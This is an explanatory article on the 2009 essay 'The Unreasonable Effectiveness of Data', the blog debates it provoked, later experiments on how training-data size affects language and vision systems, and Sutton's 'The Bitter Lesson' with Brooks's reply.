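# "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) and later arguments from scale in AI

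## What the 2009 essay argued, and the first objections

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" is a short essay on machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, three researchers at Google, published it in the March/April 2009 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for people who work on AI. They argued that for tasks involving human language, a simple method with a huge supply of examples does better than an elaborate method with fewer examples. In a notice on Google's research blog dated 26 March 2009, Pereira summarized their advice, which was to stop trying to write elegant theories, embrace complexity and make use of data.

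Others, including the AI researcher Richard Sutton in 2019, have made the same kind of argument about computing power, and forecasters of AI progress now rely on such arguments from scale. The 2009 essay is narrower than much of what came later. It covers text, photographs and tables from the web, and methods that mostly count things and look them up.

The title plays on "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences", a 1960 article in which the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why formulas as short as f = ma explain so much of physics. Nobody has found such formulas for language. Halevy and colleagues noted that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They reasoned that if the study of language can never be as elegant as physics, researchers should stop seeking elegant theories and use data to capture the complexity. In March 2009, a reader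 commenting on Seb Schmoller's blog called the title "a bit misleading", because mathematics in natural science plays the opposite role to raw data in human knowledge. The objection has some merit, but the essay's opening paragraph draws the same contrast.

### From a million words to a trillion

A corpus is a body of text collected for study or for training a model. One of the essay's three authors remembered the excitement of working as an undergraduate at Brown University with the Brown Corpus, which holds a million English words with hand-corrected part-of-speech labels. In 2006 Google released data from a corpus a million times larger. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, reported that their team had processed 1,024,908,267,229 words of text from public web pages and would publish how often each n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive words) occurred, for sequences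 of up to five words. The release listed about 13.6 million distinct words and 1.18 billion distinct five-word sequences, and it fitted on six DVDs.

The new corpus was dirty by the standards of the Brown Corpus. Nobody had corrected it or labelled its parts of speech, and the samples that Franz and Brants printed include both "serve as the indispensable" (111 occurrences) and the misspelled "serve as the indispensible" (40). Halevy and colleagues called it a step backwards in some ways but argued that its size outweighed the drawbacks, because a trillion words capture even very rare human behaviour.

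An n-gram model turns such counts into predictions. To estimate how likely a word is to come next, it divides the count of the whole sequence by the count of the sequence without its last word:

P(initial | serve as the) = count("serve as the initial") ÷ count("serve as the")

The Google release has 5,331 occurrences of "serve as the initial" and 1,390 of "serve as the inspiration", so after "serve as the" the model gives "initial" nearly four times the probability of "inspiration". A speech recogniser can use these estimates to pick the likelier wording when two words sound similar, and a translation program can use them to choose among candidate phrases. The formula gives a probability of zero to sequences that never occurred in the corpus, so researchers apply "smoothing", a family of techniques that move a little probability to them from sequences in the corpus.

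Halevy and colleagues argued that speech recognition and translation were the great successes of machine learning on language at the time because people already produced the training data in the course of other work. Translating documents is much harder than sorting them by topic, but the European Union and news agencies translate every day for their own reasons, and broadcasters caption speech, so matched inputs and outputs already exist. Few people mark the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays them to, and experts who do it often disagree. The essay's first lesson was to use existing large-scale data instead of hoping for annotated data that isn't available.

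This lesson does not quite fit the distinction between labelled data, where a person has attached the correct answer to each example, and unlabelled data, where nobody has. A French sentence beside its English translation is in effect a labelled example. The translator supplied the answer in the course of ordinary work, which saves the researcher the cost of labelling. The essay's closing recommendation of unlabelled data goes a step beyond its two best examples.

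The second lesson was that memorising examples works well when there is enough data. Early translation programs relied on elaborate rules relating the grammar of one language to that of another. By 2009 the working systems consisted mostly of large tables of matching phrases in the two languages, and their builders added a general rule only where it improved on the table, as it did for dates and numbers. Halevy and colleagues generalised from this in the essay's most quoted line: "invariably, simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". They gave no experiment to support the claim and did not cite the one that Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft had published on the question in 2001.

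They also warned against throwing away rare events, because much of what appears on the web is "individually rare but collectively frequent". Google's own release had not followed this rule. Franz and Brants discarded every word that appeared fewer than 200 times and left out five-word sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times, so the essay was wrong to say that the counts covered "all sequences up to five words long".

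### The photo experiment

Halevy and colleagues used an example from image editing as evidence that a method can fail on a small corpus and work on a large one. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that fills a hole in a photograph, such as the gap left by an unwanted car, with material from other people's photographs. They described it in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, first published in 2007. The program reduces each picture to a coarse summary of the edges and colours in each part of the frame. It compares the damaged picture's summary with those of about 2.3 million photographs from Flickr and keeps the closest scenes. It then searches those scenes for a patch that matches the surroundings of the hole, cuts the patch along an inconspicuous seam and blends it in. The user chooses among the 20 best results. No one labels the photographs, and the program cannot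 recognise objects.

Hays and Efros found their first results, with ten thousand images, "very discouraging", but saw what they described as a qualitative leap with one million. They suggested that this was because there are effectively infinitely many possible images but not so many scenes that differ in meaning. Halevy and colleagues applied the same idea to language. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, but people care to make only a finite number of distinctions, and for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering them.

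The two researchers observed the effect of size at only two collection sizes and published no curve between them. They tested the finished system by showing twenty people a mixture of real photographs and completed ones drawn from 51 test scenes. Participants judged the program's completions to be real 37% of the time, compared with 10% for an earlier method that reuses only material from the damaged picture, and 87% for real photographs. The large collection helped a great deal, but the completions were still much less convincing than real photographs. The older method did better on plain textured backgrounds.

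### What "simple" means, and the advice that followed

Halevy and colleagues used "simple" as the opposite of "elaborate", so a simple model in their sense can be very large. A model is elaborate when its designer builds many ideas about the subject into it. An n-gram model has few rules, one formula and some smoothing, but it stores an enormous number of counts, about 3.8 billion in the Google release. A program that tries to represent the grammatical relations between phrases is elaborate even if it takes up little memory. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning, distinguished how elaborate a model is from how many adjustable values it has in *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015), an article for the data-science site KDnuggets.

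Lipton also pointed out that the number of possible n-grams grows quickly with n, because a vocabulary of v words allows vⁿ sequences of length n. The 13.6 million words in Google's list allow roughly 5 × 10³⁵ five-word sequences, of which the release records about 10⁹. Memorising sequences works to the extent that people keep reusing the same small fraction of them.

The essay closes with three pieces of advice. The first is to choose methods that can learn from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it. The second is to prefer nonparametric models. A parametric model has a fixed number of adjustable values. A straight line drawn through a cloud of points, for example, has two, whether there are ten points or ten million. A nonparametric model grows with the data it stores. The photo program is of this kind, since it keeps every picture and answers each new request by looking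 up the nearest ones. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, a note on his website, Norvig wrote that he thought this approach appropriate when a domain is messy and has no simple equations, and the data points are dense enough that a new case usually has close neighbours. Halevy and colleagues did not keep strictly to this preference, since they also praised linear classifiers, which score an example by adding up weighted features. On Lipton's account, such a classifier has as many adjustable values as it has features, however many examples it learns from.

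The essay's last piece of advice was to work with the words people already use. Halevy and colleagues argued that language has had millennia to develop words for the important concepts, so there was little to gain from having a program invent abstract categories by clustering words. They wrote that such categories are hard to learn or check and tend to lose information. This recommendation has held up the least well, because the neural networks that later displaced n-gram models learn abstract representations of this sort.

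Halevy and colleagues, however, advocated more than n-gram counting. They called the choice between hand-written grammars and word statistics a "false dichotomy", since a researcher must choose a language for representing knowledge, a way of encoding a model in that language, and a way of drawing conclusions from the model, and can combine these choices freely. One system they described combined formal logic with a corpus of 100 million web pages. It could answer which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis by finding on different pages that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent the disease. Norvig later conceded, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, that a model of word-sequence probabilities cannot capture all of language, but added that a grammar without probabilities cannot either.

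### The dispute over the Semantic Web

About half of the essay concerns a rival plan for getting computers to use what is on the web, the Semantic Web, which Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila had set out in *Scientific American* in 2001. Publishers would mark up their pages and databases in formal categories that software could read without interpreting ordinary prose. If hotels agreed on one standard way to write dates, prices and locations, for example, a program could book a room at any of them. An agreed set of categories, with the relations among them, is called an ontology.

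Halevy and colleagues listed four obstacles:

- **Cost.** The easy ontologies exist, such as the one for library catalogue entries, but a long tail of rarely used concepts remains. Project Halo, which encoded the knowledge in a chemistry textbook, spent $10,000 a page. At that rate the trillion pages of the web would cost ten thousand trillion dollars.
- **Difficulty.** Anyone with a keyboard can publish a page of prose, while a service that complies with Semantic Web standards takes skills that most small sites lack.
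- **Competition.** Rival groups promote rival ontologies, and a market leader may oppose any ontology that would help its competitors.
- **Error and deception.** Logical inference takes true premises to true conclusions and has no established way of dealing with people who make mistakes or lie.

Norvig had put three of these to Berners-Lee in person at an AI conference in Boston in July 2006. Montfort (2006) recorded the exchange in *Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web*. When Norvig raised the worry that ordinary users would get the markup wrong, Berners-Lee replied that nobody was supposed to write it by hand, because simple scripts would convert existing databases. On competition, he said that once a few booksellers publish their titles, then their prices, then their stock levels, the others have to follow. Montfort could not recall his answer about deception. The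 2009 essay comes close to answering Berners-Lee's first point when it remarks that even a database-backed service is substantially harder to build than a page of text, but it does not address the bookseller example.

Even if all four obstacles vanished, markup would still leave some names ambiguous, because it can label a string as a company name without identifying the company. Hundreds of businesses are called Joe's Pizza, and "HP" probably means Hewlett-Packard in a column of technology firms but Helmerich & Payne in a column of stock-market symbols. A person or program would still have to interpret the string, and Halevy and colleagues thought the web could supply the context.

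Their main resource was tables. In *WebTables*, Cafarella, Halevy and colleagues (2008) had extracted 14.1 billion HTML tables from Google's copy of the web and used a statistical classifier to pick out the good ones, an estimated 154 million, or about 1%. From a collection of this size, researchers drew 2.5 million distinct sets of column headings, which allow inferences that nobody wrote down. If two headings, such as "Company" and "Company Name", almost never appear in the same table but appear with the same other headings, they are probably synonyms. Overlap between the entries beneath them supports the guess. Tables with the headings "Make" and "Model" also tend to have "Year", "Color" and "Mileage", so a program can suggest these to someone designing a database of cars. Marius Paşca did something similar with search queries. A search for "Apple Computer stock price" is a small piece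 of evidence that companies have stock prices, and when his system used query logs, 90% of its ten top-ranked attributes for each category were correct.

The essay did not end the dispute. Aidan Hogan, in *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, found opinion about the project's impact still divided.

### Objections and replies in 2009

Bloggers took up the essay within days, and Norvig and Pereira answered several of them. Stefano Mazzocchi wrote the angriest response, a post titled "Unreasonable Hypocrisy". Daniel Tunkelang quoted it at length on his blog, The Noisy Channel, where Norvig replied. Mazzocchi accepted that unstructured data was valuable. He objected to the essay presenting the matter as a fight and treating added structure as a waste of research effort, when Google owed its own position to structure. Web links are machine-readable marks that people place on pages, and without them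 Google would not have had such a prominent platform.

Norvig wrote that he did not see why Mazzocchi thought the authors opposed structured data, since so much of the essay was about tables. Their point was that if hundreds of millions of people already generate some kind of data, using it, noise and all, is probably better than having a few researchers produce a perfect set. This answers the charge that the essay was against structure. It is a weaker answer to the example of the link, which somebody had to design as a formal convention before millions of people could adopt it, and which succeeded because it was so easy to use. The remaining disagreement is about which conventions the public will adopt without being paid.

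Matthew Hurst raised a philosophical objection under the heading "Strings are not Meanings". He wrote that data without theory are fine up to a point, but that reasoning needs "a world of semantic objects", things for the words to stand for. In a reply with the same title (2009), Pereira called "data with no theory" a straw man. He argued that there are no semantic objects, only relations among the states of a writer's brain, the screen and the situation that the writing describes. In a post of 28 March 2009 he pointed to work by Tom Mitchell's group, which used statistics on which nouns and verbs occur together in text to help decode from brain scans the concept a person was thinking about. He compared the demand for "real" meaning beyond such associations to the old belief in a vital force. Mitchell's result suggests that word statistics correspond to something in the brain, but it hardly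 settles whether meaning consists only of associations.

A commenter on Tunkelang's blog, whom Norvig addressed as Jeremy, worried about rarely photographed places. There are millions of pictures of the Eiffel Tower, he argued, but for every such place there are millions with only a couple. If filling a hole in a photograph requires other pictures of the same place, the method will work for perhaps five places in five million. Norvig told him to read the paper and replied that the program doesn't need photographs of the same car or street, because "the system generalizes over other street scenes". Hays and Efros reported that their program only rarely found another picture of the same place, which supports Norvig's reply. They also reported that it lacked good matches more often for unusual scenes, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

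Jeremy then turned to music, where his objection has more force. He cited Oscar Celma's findings on a recommendation system covering about 10,000 artists. Half of its recommendations went to the hundred or so most popular artists and the rest to a few hundred more, which left thousands with none. Norvig answered that popularity is always concentrated and that specific questions do lead people to less popular items; a film soundtrack had led him to the Brazilian singer Seu Jorge. But he agreed that users should not have to do all the work. He also conceded that finding the same idea in two sciences that use different vocabularies was something "we as a field currently can't do". Text has a similar problem. A later post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *The sparseness of linguistic data*, described a web search for the first three words of a routine email from an accountant, which returned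 no hits.

Much of the suspicion that met the essay came from "The End of Theory", an article that Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had published nine months earlier, in June 2008. Anderson argued that scientists with enough data could stop looking for models, because correlation was sufficient. He credited Norvig with an update of a maxim by the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." According to a note on Norvig's website, a fact-checker had asked him about a similar line from a conference talk, and he replied that he had quoted Box's actual words, that essentially all models are wrong but some are useful. His point had been that if a model will be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from data, so that a person doesn't have to derive it. *Wired* printed the other version anyway. "That's a silly statement,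 I didn't say it, and I disagree with it", Norvig wrote. By Norvig's account, Anderson later told him he had been "going for a reaction".

Norvig himself held that every use of data presupposes a theory. Someone who sees a coin land heads 513 times in 1,000 and forecasts a chance of about 50% for the next toss is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin. A spelling corrector learned from data still relies on the assumption that small slips are more common than large ones. Pereira had rejected Anderson's thesis in June 2008, in a post on *The End of Theory*. Without well-chosen constraints from scientific theory, he wrote, all the number crunching "will just memorize the experimental data". This objection is compatible with the essay's praise of memorising. Stored phrases are useful because tomorrow's sentences reuse many of yesterday's,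 but a scientist who has only stored the results of past experiments cannot say much about a new one.

Duncan Hull, who worked with biomedical data, made the most practical criticism in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google* (2009). He agreed that waiting for annotated data is often futile. But text-miners in biology could mostly read only the abstracts of papers, because the full articles were behind publishers' paywalls, and few scientists had anything like Google's search logs. The DVDs of n-gram counts filled the gap only for general web text. Hull also thought annotation could be worth the effort, and cited the shared, hand-described models of metabolism in the BioModels collection as proof. He wanted to add "often" to the claim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, because elaborate models built on little data had produced plenty of good science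 and technology, including the web itself.

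## Whether more data beats a better algorithm

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, the Microsoft researchers whose experiment the 2009 essay did not cite, wanted a better grammar checker and had limited time to work on it. They could have modified a standard learning algorithm, looked for a new one or designed more sophisticated inputs. Before trying any of these, they decided to see what happened if they gave existing methods much more text, as they explained in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They published a second paper on the same task that year, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, with a different set of algorithms.

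### Choosing between "then" and "than"

The task was to fill a gap in a sentence with the right word from a set that writers often confuse. A program might have to choose between "then" and "than" in "taller ___ her brother". Nobody has to label examples by hand, because the writer of a well-edited text has nearly always chosen correctly, so a researcher can hide the word and use it as the answer. Banko and Brill averaged their results over ten pairs: accept/except, affect/effect, among/between, its/it's, peace/piece, principal/principle, then/than, their/there, weather/whether and your/you're.

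Earlier researchers had trained their programs for this task on less than a million words. When Banko and Brill did the same with the Brown Corpus, the learning curve (a plot of performance against the amount of training data) seemed to be flattening, which suggested that more text would add little. They then collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested every program on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and kept that newspaper out of the training text.

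The curves kept rising all the way to a billion words. They were roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in data added about the same amount of accuracy:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training words)

Accuracy on then/than rose from 96.24% with a million words to 98.78% with a billion, which removed about two thirds of the errors. Accuracy on among/between rose from 81.83% to 90.21%. A log-linear curve must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but none of the methods was near its limit at the million words researchers commonly used.

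*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora* compared four algorithms. Winnow and perceptron adjust the weights on clues whenever they make a mistake. Naive Bayes combines the clues as if they were independent. The fourth, a "memory-based" learner, only looks things up. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* replaced naive Bayes with decision trees and transformation-based learning, for a total of five algorithms. Banko and Brill identified only the memory-based learner's curve in that paper, because they did not want to rank the algorithms.

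This learner counts how often each candidate word appeared between a particular pair of neighbours and picks the most frequent. If it has no examples of that pair, it falls back on the word before the gap alone, then the word after, and finally whichever candidate is more common overall. With ten million words of training text, it beat all the other algorithms trained on one million. Even the worst of the five algorithms, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best of them trained on one million.

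Those two comparisons support the essay's claim as Halevy and colleagues worded it, since they set a simple model with a lot of data against more elaborate models with less. When the algorithms had equal data, their ranking changed as the data grew. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the algorithm that was worst at a million improved a great deal. Anyone who had chosen an algorithm by comparing them on a million words could therefore have chosen badly. The memory-based learner probably fell behind because it used only the two neighbouring words, while the others also used words further away and short patterns of words and parts of speech.

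Banko and Brill also tested a popular refinement, combining the votes of three algorithms. Voting improved accuracy on very small corpora, but it helped little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest corpora.

Norvig connected this work with the essay in the third edition (2010) of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Stuart Russell. A passage on very large data sets discusses Banko and Brill's results and also cites the photo program and the essay.

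### Errors that more text would not fix

Banko and Brill read through a sample of the mistakes winnow still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to sparse context, where a helpful word stood nearby but had never occurred in the training text, so more data could fix them. Another 42% came from ambiguous context, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words are not enough to decide. More data would not help with these, because the program was using the wrong clues. The remaining 1% were the newspaper's own errors.

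Most tasks also lack free labels. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part-of-speech label of every word in a billion-word corpus would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. With ideal software that found every error and let each correction fix ten of them, the cost would fall to $200,000.

Banko and Brill also tried having programs do the labelling. They trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on slightly different versions of a million labelled words and ran them on the rest of the corpus with the answers hidden. They then expanded the training data with the cases on which all ten classifiers agreed. For choosing between "then" and "than", the labelled million words alone gave an accuracy of 96.24%. Adding machine-labelled examples from 10 million words left it almost unchanged at 96.20%, and 100 million raised it to 97.15%. With 500 million it fell to 95.88%, worse than adding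 nothing. When they kept every machine label, including those on which the classifiers disagreed, 500 million words reduced accuracy to 76.04%.

Banko and Brill thought the decline was probably due to biased selection. Cases on which ten similar classifiers agree tend to be easy, so the training data become less and less like ordinary text. Training on correctly labeled cases on which the classifiers disagreed worked better than taking examples in sequence.

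Curran and Osborne raised a more basic objection in 2002. In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, they tested whether a billion words are enough to estimate the simplest statistic, a word's share of a corpus. They joined three collections of newspaper and newswire text, totaling 1.145 billion words, and recalculated each word's share after every five million words. For most very common words, such as "the", the first five million words gave an estimate within about 10% of the final one. "Speculation" took about 800 million words to get that close. The estimate for "tightness" never settled, even though the word occurred 2,652 times. It reached the final value only because the final value is the estimate from the whole corpus, which every word's estimate must match by the end.

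This happens because words come in bursts. "Cricket" had two periods of frequent use and was otherwise rare. The theorems that guarantee a stable estimate assume that each word is drawn independently with fixed odds, which is not true of newspaper text. If a word's true rate keeps changing, there is no single rate to estimate, however large the corpus. Curran and Osborne concluded that to benefit fully from very large corpora "we must spend more, and not less, time and effort" on sophisticated models, which would take account of the topic and other context.

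This is a good argument against relying on very simple models but a weaker one against collecting text. Curran and Osborne accepted that more data improved many of their estimates, and cited work that had extended Banko and Brill's finding to building thesauruses automatically. They also measured overall word frequencies rather than performance on a task. A program that chooses between "then" and "than" depends mostly on the neighbouring words, so drifting frequencies affect it less.

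### Stupid backoff

Google's translation researchers took the case for simple counting much further. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues used n-gram models to judge which of several candidate translations was the most fluent. ("Large language model" then meant a large table of counts.) They called their method of smoothing "stupid backoff". For a word w after the two words u and v, the score S is:

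S(w | u v) = count(u v w) ÷ count(u v), if "u v w" occurs in the corpus

S(w | u v) = 0.4 × S(w | v), if it does not

If "v w" does not occur either, the program multiplies by 0.4 again and uses w's share of the corpus, count(w) ÷ N, where N is the number of words in the corpus. It handles longer sequences the same way, dropping one word at a time from the front. This method is close to what Banko and Brill's memory-based learner did.

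In a patent application of the same title, Brants and colleagues (2008) illustrated counting with three lines of text, ten words in all: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". "Is a" and "is a rose" each occur twice, so "rose" after "is a" scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Neither "is a is" nor "a is" occurs, so the score for "is" after "is a" is based on how often "is" occurs alone, multiplied by 0.4 for each of the two words dropped from the context. "Is" makes up two of the ten words, so it scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/10 = 0.032. By the same method, "a" scores 0.064. The three scores add up to 1.096, so they are not probabilities. A translation program can still use them because it only has to compare candidates.

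The more refined alternative was Kneser–Ney smoothing, which subtracts a little from each count and gives that probability to other words. When it falls back on a shorter context, it uses how many different words a word has followed, not just how common it is. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a low probability after other words. Brants and colleagues found that stupid backoff was worse than Kneser–Ney on smaller corpora but approached its quality as the training data increased.

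The real advantage of stupid backoff was that it needed less computation. According to Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (2013), the Google team needed 400 machines for two days to apply the more refined Kneser–Ney method to 31 billion words, but used stupid backoff on up to 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The simpler method won because it made using more data practical, and this advantage depended on the software and hardware of 2007. Six years later, Heafield and colleagues built a Kneser–Ney model from 126 billion tokens on one machine in 2.8 days, and argued that the refined method had become practical.

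They added this model to a translation system that already used 7 billion tokens of English. The system's BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches human ones, rose by 0.8 points in each of three language pairs. The amount of text had doubled a little over four times, so each doubling added about 0.2 points. Brants and colleagues had gained about 0.5 points from each doubling of news text and less from general web pages. They tested on news, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount.

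### Neural translation loses, then wins

By 2017 neural networks were replacing tables of phrases in machine translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two approaches at eleven corpus sizes. They started with 385.7 million words of English paired with Spanish translations and halved the amount ten times. They also tested a phrase-based system with an extra n-gram model built from two billion words of Spanish. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, reproduced all the scores, some of which are below.

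| Words of English in the paired text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish text | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

(BLEU scores. Koehn and Knowles's own text gives 28.4 for the phrase-based system on the full data.)

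With the least data, the neural system was useless. It turned a sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. It overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words, so a researcher who compared the two at 10 million would have preferred the older method. It needed somewhere between 96 and 193 million words to overtake the phrase-based system with extra Spanish text.

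The phrase-based curve is close to log-linear, at about 1.2 points per doubling. The neural curve is much steeper at first, but the last doubling added 0.8 points to each, so the neural system's lead had stopped growing. Koehn and Knowles suggested that the neural system has an advantage because it can generalise between similar words and because it uses the entire input sentence and everything it has translated so far, while an n-gram model uses only a few words.

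More data helped less when they covered a different subject from the text being translated. In a separate German–English test, Koehn and Knowles trained a neural system and a phrase-based system on medical text and tried them on legal text. The neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. A neural system trained only on translations of the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

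### Three hundred million photographs

In the same year, Google researchers returned to the essay's claim using images. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) cited the essay and adapted its title in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, so the essay's influence on their work is documented. They pointed out that over five years computers had become more powerful and networks larger, while the largest standard training set, ImageNet, had stayed at about a million labelled images.

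"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled them using web signals, links between pages and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The researchers first trained a network to recognise the collection's 18,291 categories, then adapted it to other tasks, such as finding objects in photographs. On a standard test of object detection, the network scored 34.3 after initial training on ImageNet alone and 37.4 after training on both collections. When the researchers trained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images.

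The extra images helped larger networks more. A network with 50 layers gained 1.87 points, and one with 152 layers gained 3. Earlier researchers had seen performance level off at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because the earlier networks were too small. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review that included later work, also found logarithmic gains, with model size as the bottleneck.

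Training on the full collection took two months on 50 graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues called the improvements modest given the exponential increases in data. But they thought they had underestimated the benefit of more data, because they had reused training settings developed for a dataset of a million images.

### How the essay's technical advice turned out

Neural networks have since replaced phrase tables and n-gram counts, and most language work now uses large language models built on the transformer, a network design that relates each token to others in the passage. These models learn by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, and they can translate even when nobody has deliberately included paired translations. By January 2024, researchers were testing Llama2-7b, one such model, on Koehn and Knowles's six challenges, according to Slator's *LLM in Machine Translation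 Challenges*.

The essay's advice to use unlabelled text has held up well. Predicting the next token needs no human labelling because the text already contains the answer, as it did in Banko and Brill's task. The essay's preference for nonparametric models, which grow with the data they store, has held up less well. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters once its designer has chosen its size. But designers do choose larger networks for larger collections, because larger networks gain more from the extra data, as Sun and colleagues found.

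The claim that simple models won holds if "simple" means, as it does in the essay, that few of the designer's ideas are built in. Neural translation is fairly simple in this sense because it uses no phrase tables or hand-written grammar, but it has replaced the counting methods that Halevy and colleagues had in mind.

The essay's advice against learned abstract categories was mostly wrong. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, so what the network learns about one word helps it with others. The essay objected that such categories are hard to learn, which was true for small corpora, as the score of 1.6 shows, but not for large ones. The essay also warned of lost information. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based system of equal overall quality on words that had never occurred in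 training. The neural system translated 60.1% of them correctly and the phrase-based system 53.2%, although splitting words into smaller pieces accounts for some of the difference. The essay's complaint that learned categories are hard to check still held in 2017, when Koehn and Knowles wrote that the reasons for a network's word choices were "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

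## Data or computation: Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay dated 13 March 2019, he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

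His explanation is mainly economic. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as though they will always have the same amount of it, in which case adding their own knowledge of the subject would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Sutton still reasoned this way in 2026, when he said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that a doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold increase in ten years.

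Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that can make use of the extra computation. A search program tries out possible sequences of moves and compares where they lead. If every position allows 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so each 30-fold increase in computing power adds about one move of depth. Accuracy rose in a similar way with the amount of training data in Banko and Brill's log-linear learning curves.

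In principle, a researcher can use both human knowledge and more computation. Sutton argued that the two conflict in practice, because time spent on one is lost to the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. He said such knowledge always helps at first but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".

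### The four cases

Sutton's first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search with special hardware and software. Most researchers in computer chess had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalled that they "were not good losers". They said brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The program owed little of its success to learning, so people still had to supply its rules for judging a position.

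Go followed twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton considered this work irrelevant or worse once others made search effective at scale. The new programs also learned by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. From these games a program learns a value function, an estimate of how well a position is likely to turn out. Sutton explained one way of using it in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. If capturing a piece raises the estimate, the increase serves as a reward for the capture, so the program can learn from the move before the game ends. Gerry Tesauro had already built a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, on this principle. Sutton described AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as largely a scaled-up version of the same process, though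 he also credited it with an innovation in search.

The turning point in speech recognition was a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. These statistical systems, which did much more computation, won. Neural networks later improved on them by using even less human knowledge, more computation and huge training sets.

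The fourth case is computer vision. Early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches in an image. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced all these methods.

Sutton chose four fields in which computation won and gave no measurements, so the essay cannot show how often the pattern fails. He told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years.

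### Brooks's objection and the case of vision

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days after Sutton's essay appeared. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that people still put their intelligence into AI systems, but in a different place. They design the network, assemble the training set, and work out how to run the trained system on affordable chips. A fair comparison would count all of this effort, along with the money and electricity.

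Vision is a good test because Brooks and Sutton both discussed the convolutional networks that dominated it in 2019. Such a network slides a small grid of weights across a picture and applies the same weights at every position. Once it has learned to detect a wheel in one corner, it can detect a wheel anywhere. People built this in because they knew that an object can appear in any part of the frame. Reusing the weights also means that far fewer are needed. A 3 × 3 grid has nine, whereas a layer that connected each of the 10,000 pixels in a small picture to each of 10,000 outputs would have 100 million. Brooks thought that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would be pedantic and would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

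He was right about this, and Sutton's own essay mentions that modern networks use convolution. The vision case therefore supports Sutton's narrower claim that methods with less built-in knowledge overtook methods with more, but not the slogan that scale is all you need. Researchers gave up detailed ideas about what to look for in a picture, kept a very general one about position, and got much better results. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested the useful rule of building in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones, and convolution comes close to satisfying it.

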